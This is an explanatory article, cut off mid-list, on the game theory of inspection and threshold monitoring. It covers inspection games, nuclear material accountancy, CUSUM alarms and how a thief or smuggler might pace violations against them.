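# Game theory of threshold monitoring when the violator chooses the pace

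## The inspection game and how threshold monitors work

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a party that has to keep a rule but may gain by breaking it, and an inspector who checks for violations. Checking takes money and staff, so the inspector can look at only part of what goes on. Tax offices, auditors, customs services, arms-control agencies and bus companies all work under this limit. The other party, called the "violator" here even when it complies, knows that the checks are partial and can plan around them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) therefore separates inspection games from quality control and accident prevention, where nobody acts strategically.

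Many inspectors rely on a threshold monitor, a rule that raises an alarm when some observed number passes a preset level. The number might be the amount of stock missing from a warehouse or a score for how suspicious an account looks. Many of these rules come from factories, where engineers wanted to detect worn tools or drifting machines. Unlike a worn tool, a thief controls the pace, choosing when to begin, how much to take at each step, and when to pause or stop. Game theory can help examine whether a threshold still works against someone with that control. The analysis starts with a small game that leaves out pace.

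### A game with four outcomes

In the simplest inspection game, the violator and the inspector each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The violator either breaks the rule or keeps it, and the inspector either inspects or does not. Suppose an inspection always uncovers a violation if there is one. The violator gains 1 from an uncaught violation, loses 4 from a caught one, and gets 0 for keeping the rule. The inspector loses 1 whenever it inspects and 10 whenever a violation goes uncaught.

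| | Violator keeps the rule | Violator breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | inspector −1, violator 0 | inspector −1, violator −4 |
| **Inspector stays at home** | inspector 0, violator 0 | inspector −10, violator +1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other side. If the inspector is certain to inspect, the violator's best response is to obey the rule, since 0 beats −4. If the violator obeys, the inspector does best not to inspect, which saves 1. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the violator does best to break the rule, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If the violator breaks the rule, the inspector does best to inspect, losing 1 instead of 10, and the cycle repeats.

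A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. None of the four cells in the table is a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium requires the players to choose at random. Game theorists call a definite choice a pure strategy and a lottery over such choices a mixed strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

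If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, the violator's expected payoff is −4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 5*p* from breaking the rule and 0 from keeping it. These are equal at *p* = 0.2. If the violator breaks the rule with probability *q*, the inspector loses 10*q* on average by staying at home and 1 by inspecting. These are equal at *q* = 0.1. So in equilibrium the inspector inspects one time in five and the violator breaks the rule one time in ten.

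Although both players are indifferent between their options at these odds, other odds would not be stable. If the inspector inspected only 15 percent of the time, a violation would bring 0.25 on average, so the violator would always commit one. If the violator broke the rule 15 percent of the time, the inspector would lose 1.5 on average by not inspecting and so would always inspect, and the violator would then do better to comply. Each player's odds depend on the other player's payoffs, so a heavier penalty in this game changes how often the inspector inspects, not how often violations occur.

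Over a hundred such occasions, the inspector makes twenty inspections on average, and eighteen of them find nothing. The violator breaks the rule ten times and gets away with it eight times. The eight gains and the two penalties of 4 cancel, so the violator does no better than if it had always complied. The inspector loses 100 in total, the same as if it had inspected every time.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies the same structure to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A dodger pays as much on average as an honest passenger, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus offers two reasons for the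 gap. Passengers differ in when and how often they travel, and the checks were not purely random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. The second reason matters here because the violators had learned something about the monitor that the model assumed they could not know.

Inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) includes a probability λ that an inspection catches a violation. Adding it to the table above divides both equilibrium probabilities by λ. If inspections catch only half of all violations, the inspector has to inspect 40 percent of the time, and violations rise to 20 percent. Once λ falls to 0.2, a violator no longer expects to lose by violating, even if inspection is certain.

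This game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain does not always equal the other's loss. For example, inspecting an honest party lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 without raising the other player's. Many models of inspection over time are zero-sum, however. Avenhaus and Krieger often assume that the violation will happen and that the players care only about the time until detection, which the violator tries to lengthen and the inspector tries to shorten. This avoids the need for numbers like the 1, the 4 and the 10, which people can estimate only roughly, if at all. But because such a model assumes the violation, it cannot be used to determine whether inspections would have deterred it.

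### Origins in arms control

The model originated in Cold War arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and RAND, an American research organisation, published what was probably the first inspection game in the open literature. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) gave an inspector a fixed number of inspections to use on a longer series of items or events. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or earth tremors under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be a hidden explosion. Dresher already warned that the other side might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws samples.

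In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), Maschler then let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance, which a party planning to break its promise can hardly do. Later writers retold the Dresher–Maschler game as one between a customs officer and a smuggler, and Ferguson and Melolidakis present it that way in *On the Inspection Game*.

These early studies paid little attention to measurement error. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), that changed with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the treaty mainly through bookkeeping. At the end of each period, it compares the nuclear material that a plant should have, according to its books, with the material that is physically there. The two figures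 never agree exactly, because nobody can weigh and sample such material perfectly. The inspector therefore has to use a statistical threshold to decide whether a gap is measurement error or theft.

### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose a plant handles a valuable powder. Each week the staff weigh the powder and subtract the result from the amount in the books, so missing powder makes the gap positive. In a week when nobody takes any powder, the gap is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The inspector raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold.

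A false alarm is an alarm in a week without theft, and a missed detection is a week of theft without an alarm. The table gives the chance of each for four thresholds and two sizes of theft.

| Threshold (kg) | False alarm in an honest week | Average time between false alarms | Miss, if the thief takes 1 kg | Miss, if the thief takes 3 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 6 weeks | 50% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 44 weeks | 84% | 16% |
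| 2.4 | 0.8% | 122 weeks | 92% | 27% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 741 weeks | 98% | 50% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed thefts. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an inspector can rule out false alarms only by never raising an alarm, and missed thefts only by always raising one. More accurate scales would reduce both kinds of error at once, unlike a change in the threshold.

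The two right-hand columns differ only in how much the thief takes, which the thief chooses. *Statistical Acceptance Sampling in a Competitive Environment* models this choice in a nuclear accounting game, where the diverter controls the mean of the inventory difference and the defender does not know that mean.

For a monitor that runs every week, average times are more useful than the chance of error in a single week. The false-alarm interval, γ, is the average time between alarms when nobody is violating. The detection delay is the average time from the start of a violation to the alarm. With a threshold of 2.4 kg, γ is 122 weeks, and the detection delay for a steady theft of 1 kg a week is about 12 weeks. Engineers call both quantities average run lengths. According to SAS, a maker of statistical software, the aim is a long average run length when the process is on target and a short one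 when it has shifted.

How long γ should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Medical and biological researchers fix the false-alarm rate by convention, but Avenhaus and Krieger argue that nuclear safeguards cannot do the same, because a false accusation has serious consequences for both the state and the agency. False alarms also change the game. In one of the models in Avenhaus's 2004 paper, inspections are free, and as long as false alarms are impossible, the state complies whenever the chance of a miss is low enough, which means below 80 percent with the payoffs of 1 and −4 used above. Once false alarms are possible and lower the inspector's payoff, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium. If the state always complied, the inspector would rather not verify, to avoid false alarms, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. The risk of false alarms discourages inspection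 in this model, as the cost of 1 per inspection does in the four-cell table.

### Three monitors on one series

Suppose the plant records the gaps below over ten weeks. Nothing is missing in the first five. From week 6 a thief takes 1 kg every week, and the measurement error goes on as before.

| Week | Gap (kg) | Running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
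| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 4.0 | **3.1** |
| 10 | 1.4 | **5.4** | 4.0 |

**A limit on each observation** compares each week's gap with a fixed level, without using earlier weeks. Quality engineers call it a Shewhart chart. With the limit at 2.4 kg, it raises no alarm in these ten weeks because the largest gap is 1.8 kg. Such a chart catches large, sudden changes well, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains, but is slow to detect small ones. Engineers can add warning rules to make it more sensitive, but according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, those rules also make false alarms far more frequent.

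**A limit on the running total**, or cumulative-total test, adds up all the gaps since the start and compares the sum with one threshold. With the threshold at 5 kg, the alarm comes in week 10. A theft in week 6 still counts in week 60, but the measurement errors also stay in the sum. After ten weeks without theft, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2 kg and a 6 percent chance of exceeding 5 kg. After a hundred such weeks, the standard deviation is 10 kg and the chance is about 31 percent. The inspector therefore has to close the account at some date or raise the threshold over time.

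**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, also accumulates evidence but throws away whatever points towards innocence. Each week the inspector takes the previous value, adds the new gap, subtracts a small allowance *k*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

*S*(this week) = the larger of 0 and *S*(last week) + gap − *k*

The alarm goes off when *S* passes a threshold *h*. The last column uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3. The allowance and the reset keep *S* at zero through the honest weeks. *S* climbs once the theft begins. In week 9, after four thefts, it reaches 3.1 and sets off the alarm.

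One short series is weak evidence of which monitor is better, so averages are a better basis for comparison. With these settings, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 118 weeks on average, close to the 122 weeks for the single-week limit at 2.4 kg. CUSUM detects a steady theft of 1 kg a week after an average of 6.4 weeks, about half the delay of the single-week limit. At 3 kg a week, the single-week limit is slightly faster, taking about 1.4 weeks against 1.8 for CUSUM. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the shift, and anyone setting up a CUSUM has to choose *k* and *h* for a particular size. In a factory, experience with the machines is a fair guide to that size.

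### What a violator with control of pace can choose

All these averages describe a shift that begins at some moment and then stays at the same size. This is a reasonable description of a broken machine, because physics determines the size of the fault, which does not respond to the chart and persists until somebody repairs it. A thief who knows the rule can depart from this pattern in several ways, which the same ten weeks can illustrate.

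The thief can choose when to start. By the end of week 5, the running total has drifted down to −1.1 by chance. A thief who knows this, perhaps from keeping the books, can remove about 6 kg before the total is likely to reach 5, compared with about 5 kg when starting from a total of zero. CUSUM resets negative totals to zero partly to remove this advantage.

The thief also chooses the rate. A thief who takes less than the allowance of 0.5 kg a week adds less to the CUSUM on average than the inspector subtracts, so only an unlucky run of measurement errors will set off the alarm. Taking everything in one week makes an alarm almost certain, but it comes after the powder is gone.

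Pauses work especially well against CUSUM. Suppose the thief stops after week 8, when the value is 2.5. With the same measurement errors as before, the gaps in weeks 9 and 10 would be 0.1 and 0.4, and the value would fall to 2.1 and then 2.0. If the thief waits long enough, the CUSUM value will probably return to zero without an alarm, even though 3 kg is gone. The running total would still include the 3 kg, though mixed with a growing sum of measurement errors.

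Finally, the thief can abandon the violation for good after taking enough or seeing an inspector at the gate. Whether a later alarm is still useful depends on the case. The IAEA works with "conversion times", the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. These range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. If the alarm comes after the conversion time has passed, the inspector has lost, even if the average delay is short.

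How freely a violator can use these options depends on what it can see. Avenhaus and Krieger sort their models partly by whether the violator fixes its whole plan at the outset or watches the inspections and adjusts as it goes. On-site visits are visible to the people under inspection, while remote surveillance may not be. Some reliability engineers pessimistically assume that equipment will fail at the worst possible moment, and the resulting inspection schedules resemble those for a real opponent. But even these engineers don't need to consider a fault that stops when the chart gets close to its limit, as a violator could.

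*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) distinguishes an inspection from an ordinary hypothesis test, which takes the data as given. An inspection is a game because the party under test can manipulate the data to hide what it is doing. Spreading a theft over time is one way to do this, and it requires no forged records. It suits a violator who needs a certain total and does not much mind when each part arrives. The sequential game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) allows for such a case, because the most valuable reward may come only with the last of a series of thefts, when the stolen nuclear material is enough for a bomb.

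## Spreading a fixed total of theft over several periods

The IAEA plans its reactor inspections around significant quantities, the amounts of material that could be enough for a bomb. *Nu Tools* (2021) gives these as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. A violator who wants a bomb therefore knows how much to take, but can still choose how to divide the total over time.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, study how to spread the theft as a game between a plant operator and an inspector. They treat the total as a critical mass, so stealing less is worthless to the violator and harmless to the inspector, and stealing more adds nothing. This is a strong assumption, and it would be a poor fit for a cashier who steals money, since half the money is worth about half as much. But it separates the question of when to steal from how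 much to steal.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call the gap between the books and the stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF. For one period it is

MUF = opening stock + net inflow − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 100 kg, takes in 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and then finds 109.2 kg in the store, its MUF is 0.8 kg. A theft of *m* kg during the month raises the average MUF from zero to *m*. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that measurement errors follow a normal distribution and that the plant's records are not falsified, so the violator relies on measurement error to conceal the theft.

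The MUFs of neighbouring months are not independent, because March's closing stock is also April's opening stock. If the staff overstate that stock by 1 kg, March's MUF is 1 kg too low and April's is 1 kg too high, and the errors cancel when the inspector adds the two months together.

### The best test and the best plan

In the first version of the game, time is unimportant. At the start, the violator divides the total *M* into amounts *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ for the *n* periods and cannot revise this plan. The inspector waits until the end and decides from all *n* MUFs whether to raise an alarm. It may use any statistical test whose probability of a false alarm over the whole stretch is at most α. For a given α, the violator wants to minimize the probability of detection and the inspector wants to maximize it, so this part of the conflict is zero-sum.

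Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the MUFs, a table with the variance of each period's error on the diagonal and the covariances between periods elsewhere. Write **1** for a column of *n* ones. The product Σ**1** then lists the row sums of the table, and **1**′Σ**1** is the sum of all its entries, which equals the variance of the MUFs' total. The solution, which Avenhaus found in 1986, has three parts:

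- The inspector adds up all the MUFs and raises an alarm if the total exceeds √(**1**′Σ**1**) · U(1 − α).
- The violator divides its theft in proportion to Σ**1**.
- The probability of detection is Φ(*M*/√(**1**′Σ**1**) − U(1 − α)).

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and U is the inverse of Φ, so U(0.95) is about 1.645. The inspector uses the cumulative-total test, known in nuclear accounting as CUMUF.

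Each entry of Σ**1** is the covariance between one period's MUF and the total. The violator therefore takes most in the periods whose errors contribute most to the error of the total. If the periods' errors are independent and June's has twice the standard deviation of May's, the violator takes four times as much in June. Suppose instead that each month's closing stocktaking also opens the next month, and that every stocktaking has an error variance of 1 and every month's flow an error variance of 0.5. Over a year, the errors of the eleven middle stocktakings cancel in the total, leaving those of the first and last stocktakings and the flows. A violator who needs 6 kg takes 1.125 kg in each of the first and last months and 0.375 kg in each of the other ten.

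The two strategies form an equilibrium. If the inspector uses the total, every way of dividing the theft raises the average of the total by the same *M*, so the violator cannot gain by changing its plan. If the violator follows the plan above and the inspector knows it, both hypotheses are fully specified, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the most powerful test between them. That test uses a weighted sum of the MUFs, with weights that depend on the plan. For a plan proportional to Σ**1**, the weights are all equal and the weighted sum is just the total, so the inspector cannot gain by changing its test either.

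This also explains why the violator need not randomise over plans. In the four-cell game of inspecting or staying at home, an inspector who knew the violator's choice could exploit it, so the violator had to choose at random. Here, an inspector who knew the violator's schedule could still do no better than add up the MUFs. The violator still randomises over whether to steal at all.

### A year of theft in twelve parts

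In this example, a thief needs to take 6 kg over twelve months. The monthly errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the inspector accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the year. If the inspector judges each month separately, the monthly threshold must be 2.63 kg so that the chances of a false alarm in the twelve months combine to 5 percent. If the inspector uses the year's total instead, the threshold is 5.70 kg. The table gives the probability of an alarm for five ways of taking the 6 kg.

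| How the thief takes 6 kg | Separate monthly limits | Cumulative-total test |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 3 kg in each of two months | 88% | 53% |
| 2 kg in each of three months | 62% | 53% |
| 1 kg in each of six months | 29% | 53% |
| 0.5 kg in each of twelve months | 18% | 53% |

Monthly limits are very good at detecting a quick theft but bad at detecting a slow one. The thief chooses the pace, so the inspector can rely only on the lowest figure in each column. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, call the best such figure the guaranteed probability of detection, and the cumulative-total test achieves it. However, that test is much weaker against quick theft. If the inspector knew that all 6 kg would go in June, it could look at June alone and detect the theft almost every time. Spreading the theft evenly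 is the thief's best plan because an inspector who guesses it gains no advantage.

The 53 percent chance of detection also depends on the thief taking all the material within a year. If the thief spreads the same 6 kg over 48 months, each with its own independent error, and the inspector keeps α at 5 percent for the whole period, the cumulative-total test raises an alarm with probability 22 percent. That probability drops to 14 percent over 120 months and about 9 percent over 480. With more months, it keeps falling towards 5 percent, the chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything.

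If the errors in each period are independent and have standard deviation σ, their total over *n* periods has a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The amount a thief can take at a given risk of detection therefore grows with the square root of the number of periods. At even odds of detection, the thief in the example can take 5.7 kg over 12 months, 11.4 kg over 48 and 18 kg over 120. Quadrupling the time doubles the total theft but halves the monthly amount. This is a weakness against violators who can wait, although the test is otherwise the best available.

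The square root comes from the independence of the errors, but the total error grows more slowly in some real accounts and faster in others. If the staff measured the flows perfectly, only the first and last stocktakings would add error to the total, and the thief would gain nothing by waiting longer. A flow meter that always reads slightly wrong adds the same error every month, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of months, and so does the theft it can hide. Avenhaus and colleagues count such persistent errors among the reasons the MUFs are correlated.

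### What the extra stocktakings are good for

The stocktakings in the middle of the year cancel out of the total, so they do not help an inspector who wants the highest guaranteed probability of detection. Engineers had proposed taking stock more often, a practice called near-real-time accountancy, both to catch a theft sooner and to improve the chance of catching it at all. They hoped for the second benefit in large plants, where measurement errors over a long period can hide the loss of a significant quantity. The theorem rules out that benefit, at least against a violator who spreads the theft in the best way.

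The inspector can detect theft sooner by testing the balances along the way, but has the highest probability of detecting it by waiting until the end and testing the whole balance. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* also concludes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. When Avenhaus and his two co-authors compared the leading tests on a model reprocessing plant with a throughput of 1,000 tonnes a year, they found that none was best in all circumstances.

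The IAEA derives its detection deadlines from the conversion times. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) lists deadlines of three months for plutonium in spent or core fuel and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. An inspector who balances the plutonium account only in December may discover a January theft nine months after the deadline.

### How many false alarms to accept

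So far α has been a given number. Avenhaus and Zamir derive it from a second game, which is not zero-sum and which decides whether the violator steals at all. An undetected theft brings the violator 1, a detected theft costs it *b*, and a false alarm costs an honest operator a smaller amount *h*. In equilibrium the violator must be indifferent between stealing and complying, which requires

β = (*b* − *h*α)/(1 + *b*)

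where β is the probability that a theft goes undetected. The statistical test ties β to α as well, and only one pair of values satisfies both conditions. Avenhaus obtains the same kind of condition for arms-control verification in general.

With a penalty of 4, a false-alarm cost of 1 and the twelve-month example above, α is about 0.5 percent. The inspector sets the threshold at 8.9 kg and detects only 20 percent of thefts. Accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would raise the detection rate to 53 percent, but the violator would then comply, and the inspector, with no thefts to detect, would want to relax the test again. An inspector who can commit to a rule can avoid this, which is one reason to announce the rule in advance.

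### When early detection counts and the violator can retreat

The static game ignores that the inspector may care how soon it discovers a theft, and that the violator may reconsider its plan after seeing the first results. Both matter for pace. Avenhaus and Zamir include them in a two-period game, with amounts scaled so that the violator's total is 1.

In the first period the violator takes some share *m* between 0 and 1. Both players then see the first MUF, which an operator who keeps the books would normally know. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or continues. If the game continues, the violator either completes the theft by taking the remaining 1 − *m* or retreats and takes nothing more. Both players see the second MUF, and the inspector makes its final decision.

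Avenhaus and Zamir first check their model without its new features, so the inspector attaches no value to early detection and the violator cannot retreat. The inspector may raise an alarm after the first period, but in equilibrium it always waits and applies the cumulative-total test to the sum of the two MUFs. If measurement errors are equal, the violator takes half in each period. They prove this result, and the equilibrium is unique apart from a trivial one in which the violator always steals and the inspector always raises an alarm. Other equilibria would need patterns of error that cannot arise if the plant measures its stocks and flows independently.

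With the two features restored, Avenhaus and Zamir prove that both players must use thresholds. The inspector raises an alarm in the first period if the first MUF exceeds a fixed level, and in the second period if the second MUF exceeds a level that falls as the first MUF rises. The violator completes the theft only if it has already taken more than a certain amount, which rises with the first MUF. A violator that has taken most of the material will accept more risk to finish than one that has taken only a little.

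They also prove that no equilibrium exists in which one first-period amount is certain. If the inspector knew that the violator had taken exactly *m*, it would learn nothing about the theft so far from the first MUF and would have no reason to raise an alarm in the first period. It would set a lower second threshold for a larger *m*, because a violator with little left to take can finish easily. The violator would therefore do best to leave the whole theft for the second period. But an inspector who expects no theft in the first period attributes a large first MUF to measurement error, so the violator could then take everything in the first period at less risk than in the second.

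This is consistent with the earlier finding that the violator needs no lottery over schedules. Complying also means taking zero in the first period, so the violator can keep the inspector uncertain by sometimes complying. Avenhaus and Zamir strongly conjecture, but could not prove, that the violator randomizes only in this way, so that in equilibrium the first-period amount is either zero or one particular positive share. They assume this form to compute equilibria because the general equations are too complex to solve by hand, and all their numerical results for this game depend on that assumption.

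The finding that the violator never retreats also depends on the conjecture that the violator only ever steals one positive amount in the first period. In any equilibrium with a finite number of possible first-period amounts, a violator who has stolen the largest amount would give up at exactly the first-period MUF (material unaccounted for) at which the inspector raises an alarm. If there is only one positive amount, a violator who has stolen it therefore has reason to continue unless an alarm has already ended the game. If there are two or more, a violator who had stolen one of the smaller ones would retreat after some first readings, so the option to retreat might matter if the conjecture is false. The computed examples also impose the same penalty for every alarm, however much the violator has stolen, so stopping halfway does not reduce the penalty.

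### The computed equilibria

In the computed games, the inspector loses 1 from an undetected theft and somewhat less from any alarm, true or false. It also loses *d* times the first-period share if it lets the game continue. This "time factor" *d* represents the value of early detection. In the next table, the penalty is fixed at 2.0 and the inspector's loss from an alarm at 0.8.

| Time factor *d* | Share taken in the first period | First-period alarm level | False-alarm probability | Probability of theft |
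|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.28 | 8.0% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 8.5% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.72 | 10.6% | 59% |

When early detection matters more, the inspector lowers its first-period alarm level. Anything the violator takes early then faces a stricter first test and still counts in the second, so the violator moves more of the theft to the end. This reduces early theft, which is part of what the inspector wanted, but it does not reduce theft overall by much. In all three rows, a theft that takes place goes undetected about 60 percent of the time. Avenhaus and Zamir conclude that the time factor noticeably changes the strategies but hardly affects overall performance.

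The penalty has a larger effect. These figures are for a time factor of 0.05.

| Penalty *b* | Probability of theft | Detection if there is a theft | Probability of an undetected theft | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% | 86% | 12% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 54% | 32% | 16% |
| 2.8 | 54% | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| 6.0 | 41% | 16% | 35% | 2% |

Theft becomes steadily rarer as the penalty rises, but undetected theft first becomes more common, peaks at a penalty of about 2.8, and then declines. With a heavier penalty, a lower chance of detection is enough to keep the violator indifferent, so the inspector raises its thresholds and avoids many false alarms. At first, detection falls faster than theft. Someone who judged the policy by detected thefts would see them fall from about 75 percent of games to under 7 percent, and might attribute the whole drop to deterrence when part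 of it comes from weaker detection.

In the simple four-cell game, a heavier penalty changed only how often the inspector inspected. Here it also makes violation less frequent, because the inspector chooses among many thresholds instead of just whether to inspect. At a higher threshold, the inspector acts only on stronger evidence. Such strong evidence can leave the inspector indifferent between acting and not acting only if theft was unlikely to begin with.

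Avenhaus and Zamir also varied the inspector's own loss from an alarm, with the penalty at 1.2 and the time factor at 0.05. When that loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of theft rises from 6 to 84 percent, but the false-alarm probability stays near 15 or 16 percent and the detection probability near 54 percent. The violator steals more often because the inspector is reluctant to raise an alarm, but the inspector also expects more theft, so the test stays almost the same. Two inspectorates could therefore publish nearly the same error rates even if theft were fourteen times as likely at one as at the other.

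The very high rates of theft in both tables follow from the chosen payoffs and are not forecasts. An alarm is nearly as bad for this inspector as an undetected theft. The error rates also imply imprecise measurement, with a standard error in each period as large as the total the violator aims to steal. The directions of change are more informative than the levels, but they come from only two periods. Avenhaus and Zamir conjecture that threshold strategies, and a version of the cumulative-total result, hold for any number of periods.

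### Choosing how much to carry each time

A customs patrol can detect smuggling only by intercepting a shipment, whereas an accountant can compare the books with the stock at the end of the year. Hohzaki (2011), in *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband*, examines a smuggler who has a stock of contraband and a limited number of days to move it. Nearly all earlier models of this kind let the smuggler choose only whether to smuggle on a given day. Hohzaki also lets the smuggler choose how many units to carry.

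Customs has fewer patrols than days. A shipment always gets through on a day without a patrol. If customs patrols on the day of a shipment, it may capture the smuggler, which ends the game, or the smuggler may escape but lose the cargo, or the shipment may get through. The smuggler gains 1 for each unit delivered, and customs gains a fixed reward *R* for a capture. The game is zero-sum. After each day both sides know what the other did, so Hohzaki can solve the game backwards from the last day.

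Whether the smuggler should divide the cargo depends on how the risk of capture varies with the size of the shipment. In the first case, a patrol that meets a shipment of any size captures the smuggler with probability *p*₁ and lets the cargo through with probability *p*₂. Hohzaki proves that the smuggler then ships everything at once or nothing. Dividing the cargo would only expose the smuggler to the same risk several times, and a capture would forfeit the remaining stock. Earlier modellers had assumed a single shipment, and Hohzaki's theorem gives a basis for that assumption.

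With *n* days and *k* patrols left, and a cargo of *x* units large enough that *p*₂*x* exceeds *p*₁*R*, the solution is simple. Customs patrols today with probability *k*/*n*, and the smuggler ships with probability 1/*n*, which makes every remaining day equally likely. The smuggler's expected gain is

*x* − (*k*/*n*) · [*p*₁*R* + (1 − *p*₂)*x*]

The bracket is the smuggler's average loss from meeting a patrol, and *k*/*n* is the chance of meeting one. In one of Hohzaki's examples, the smuggler has five units and six days, customs has two patrols, *R* is 2, and the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The smuggler's expected gain is 3.43. With a smaller cargo, the smuggler is more cautious and may let the days run out without shipping anything.

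In the second case, larger shipments are easier to catch. Hohzaki sets the chance that a patrol captures the smuggler at 10 percent for one unit, 45 percent for two, 70 percent for three and 80 percent for four. The smuggler now mostly carries one unit at a time. With four units, four days and a patrol every day, a smuggler who carries one unit daily gains 2.41 on average, while one who carries all four on a single day loses 0.8 on average. The chance of being caught is about 34 percent over the four small trips and 80 percent on the single large one.

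The smuggler becomes less patient when there are more units than days. With five units, two days and one patrol, the smuggler carries one unit on the first day with probability 0.7 and all five with probability 0.3. Customs patrols that day with probability 0.39. These results come from a numerical example, and Hohzaki offers no general theorem for risks that rise with size.

The two cases fit the twelve-month table. An inspector with separate monthly limits is like a patrol whose chance of success rises steeply with the size of the shipment, so the thief takes a little each month. Under a cumulative-total test, the thief gains nothing by dividing the theft, because the inspector adds the small amounts together. Customs could do the same only if it could measure how much contraband had already come in.

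In Hohzaki's game, customs and the smuggler both know how much stock the smuggler has left at the start of each day. Few real inspectors could expect to know this. In von Stengel's recursive game, the violator may also be accumulating material towards a target, but under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded.

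## Choosing how fast to violate against a sequential alarm

A thief who taps a fuel pipeline has no fixed total to reach and no deadline, and wants to take as much fuel as possible before an alarm sounds. The operator monitors the pipeline indefinitely, continually comparing the fuel going in with the fuel coming out, and the alarm sounds when a running measure of the loss gets too high. The amount stolen by then, the damage before detection, is the rate of theft multiplied by the detection delay. Stealing more slowly lowers the rate but lengthens the delay, so the best pace depends on how fast the delay grows as the rate falls.

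### Theft at a fixed rate

Suppose the two meters disagree by a random amount each minute, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 litre. These errors are independent from minute to minute. The thief takes μ litres a minute.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measures how fast the evidence of theft builds up. It is the average, while the theft is going on, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reading's likelihood under theft and its likelihood under honest operation. If theft shifts the readings by μ litres and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 litre, *D* is μ²/2. Halving the rate of theft therefore cuts the evidence per minute to a quarter.

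In 1971 Lorden derived the shortest delay an inspector can achieve if false alarms may come no more often than once every γ minutes on average. For large γ, it is about

log γ / *D*

where log is the natural logarithm. This is a worst-case delay, because the theft starts when the earlier readings help the inspector least. For a CUSUM, that is when its value stands at zero. Moustakides later proved that a CUSUM with the right threshold achieves the minimum exactly.

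The delay grows only logarithmically with γ, which helps the inspector. Against a theft of 1 litre a minute, the best CUSUM has an average delay of about 10 minutes if γ is a thousand minutes, 24 minutes if γ is a million, and 38 minutes if γ is a billion. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore adds only about 14 minutes to the delay.

### A thief who knows the false-alarm interval

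Lorden's result assumes that the rate of theft stays fixed as γ grows. A thief who knows γ can choose a lower rate when γ is larger, and then the formula no longer holds. For example, if γ is a million minutes (about 23 months) and the thief takes 0.001 litres a minute, the formula gives a delay of 27.6 million minutes, which is more than 50 years. But the alarm would sound by chance after 23 months on average even if nobody stole anything.

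Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out the correct delay. They replace the minute-by-minute readings with a continuous random motion, for which exact formulas exist. If the inspector tunes a CUSUM to the rate μ and sets its threshold at *h*, then

false-alarm interval = (2/μ²)(*e*^*h* − *h* − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²)(*e*^(−*h*) + *h* − 1)

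Here *h* is in units of evidence, and dividing it by μ gives a threshold in litres. The inspector sets the first expression equal to γ, solves for *h* and puts the result into the second. The answer depends mainly on γμ². Over one false-alarm interval the thief takes μγ litres, while the measurement errors add up to about √γ litres. The ratio of the two is μ√γ, and γμ² is its square. As γ grows, the delay can behave in three ways:

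- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²).
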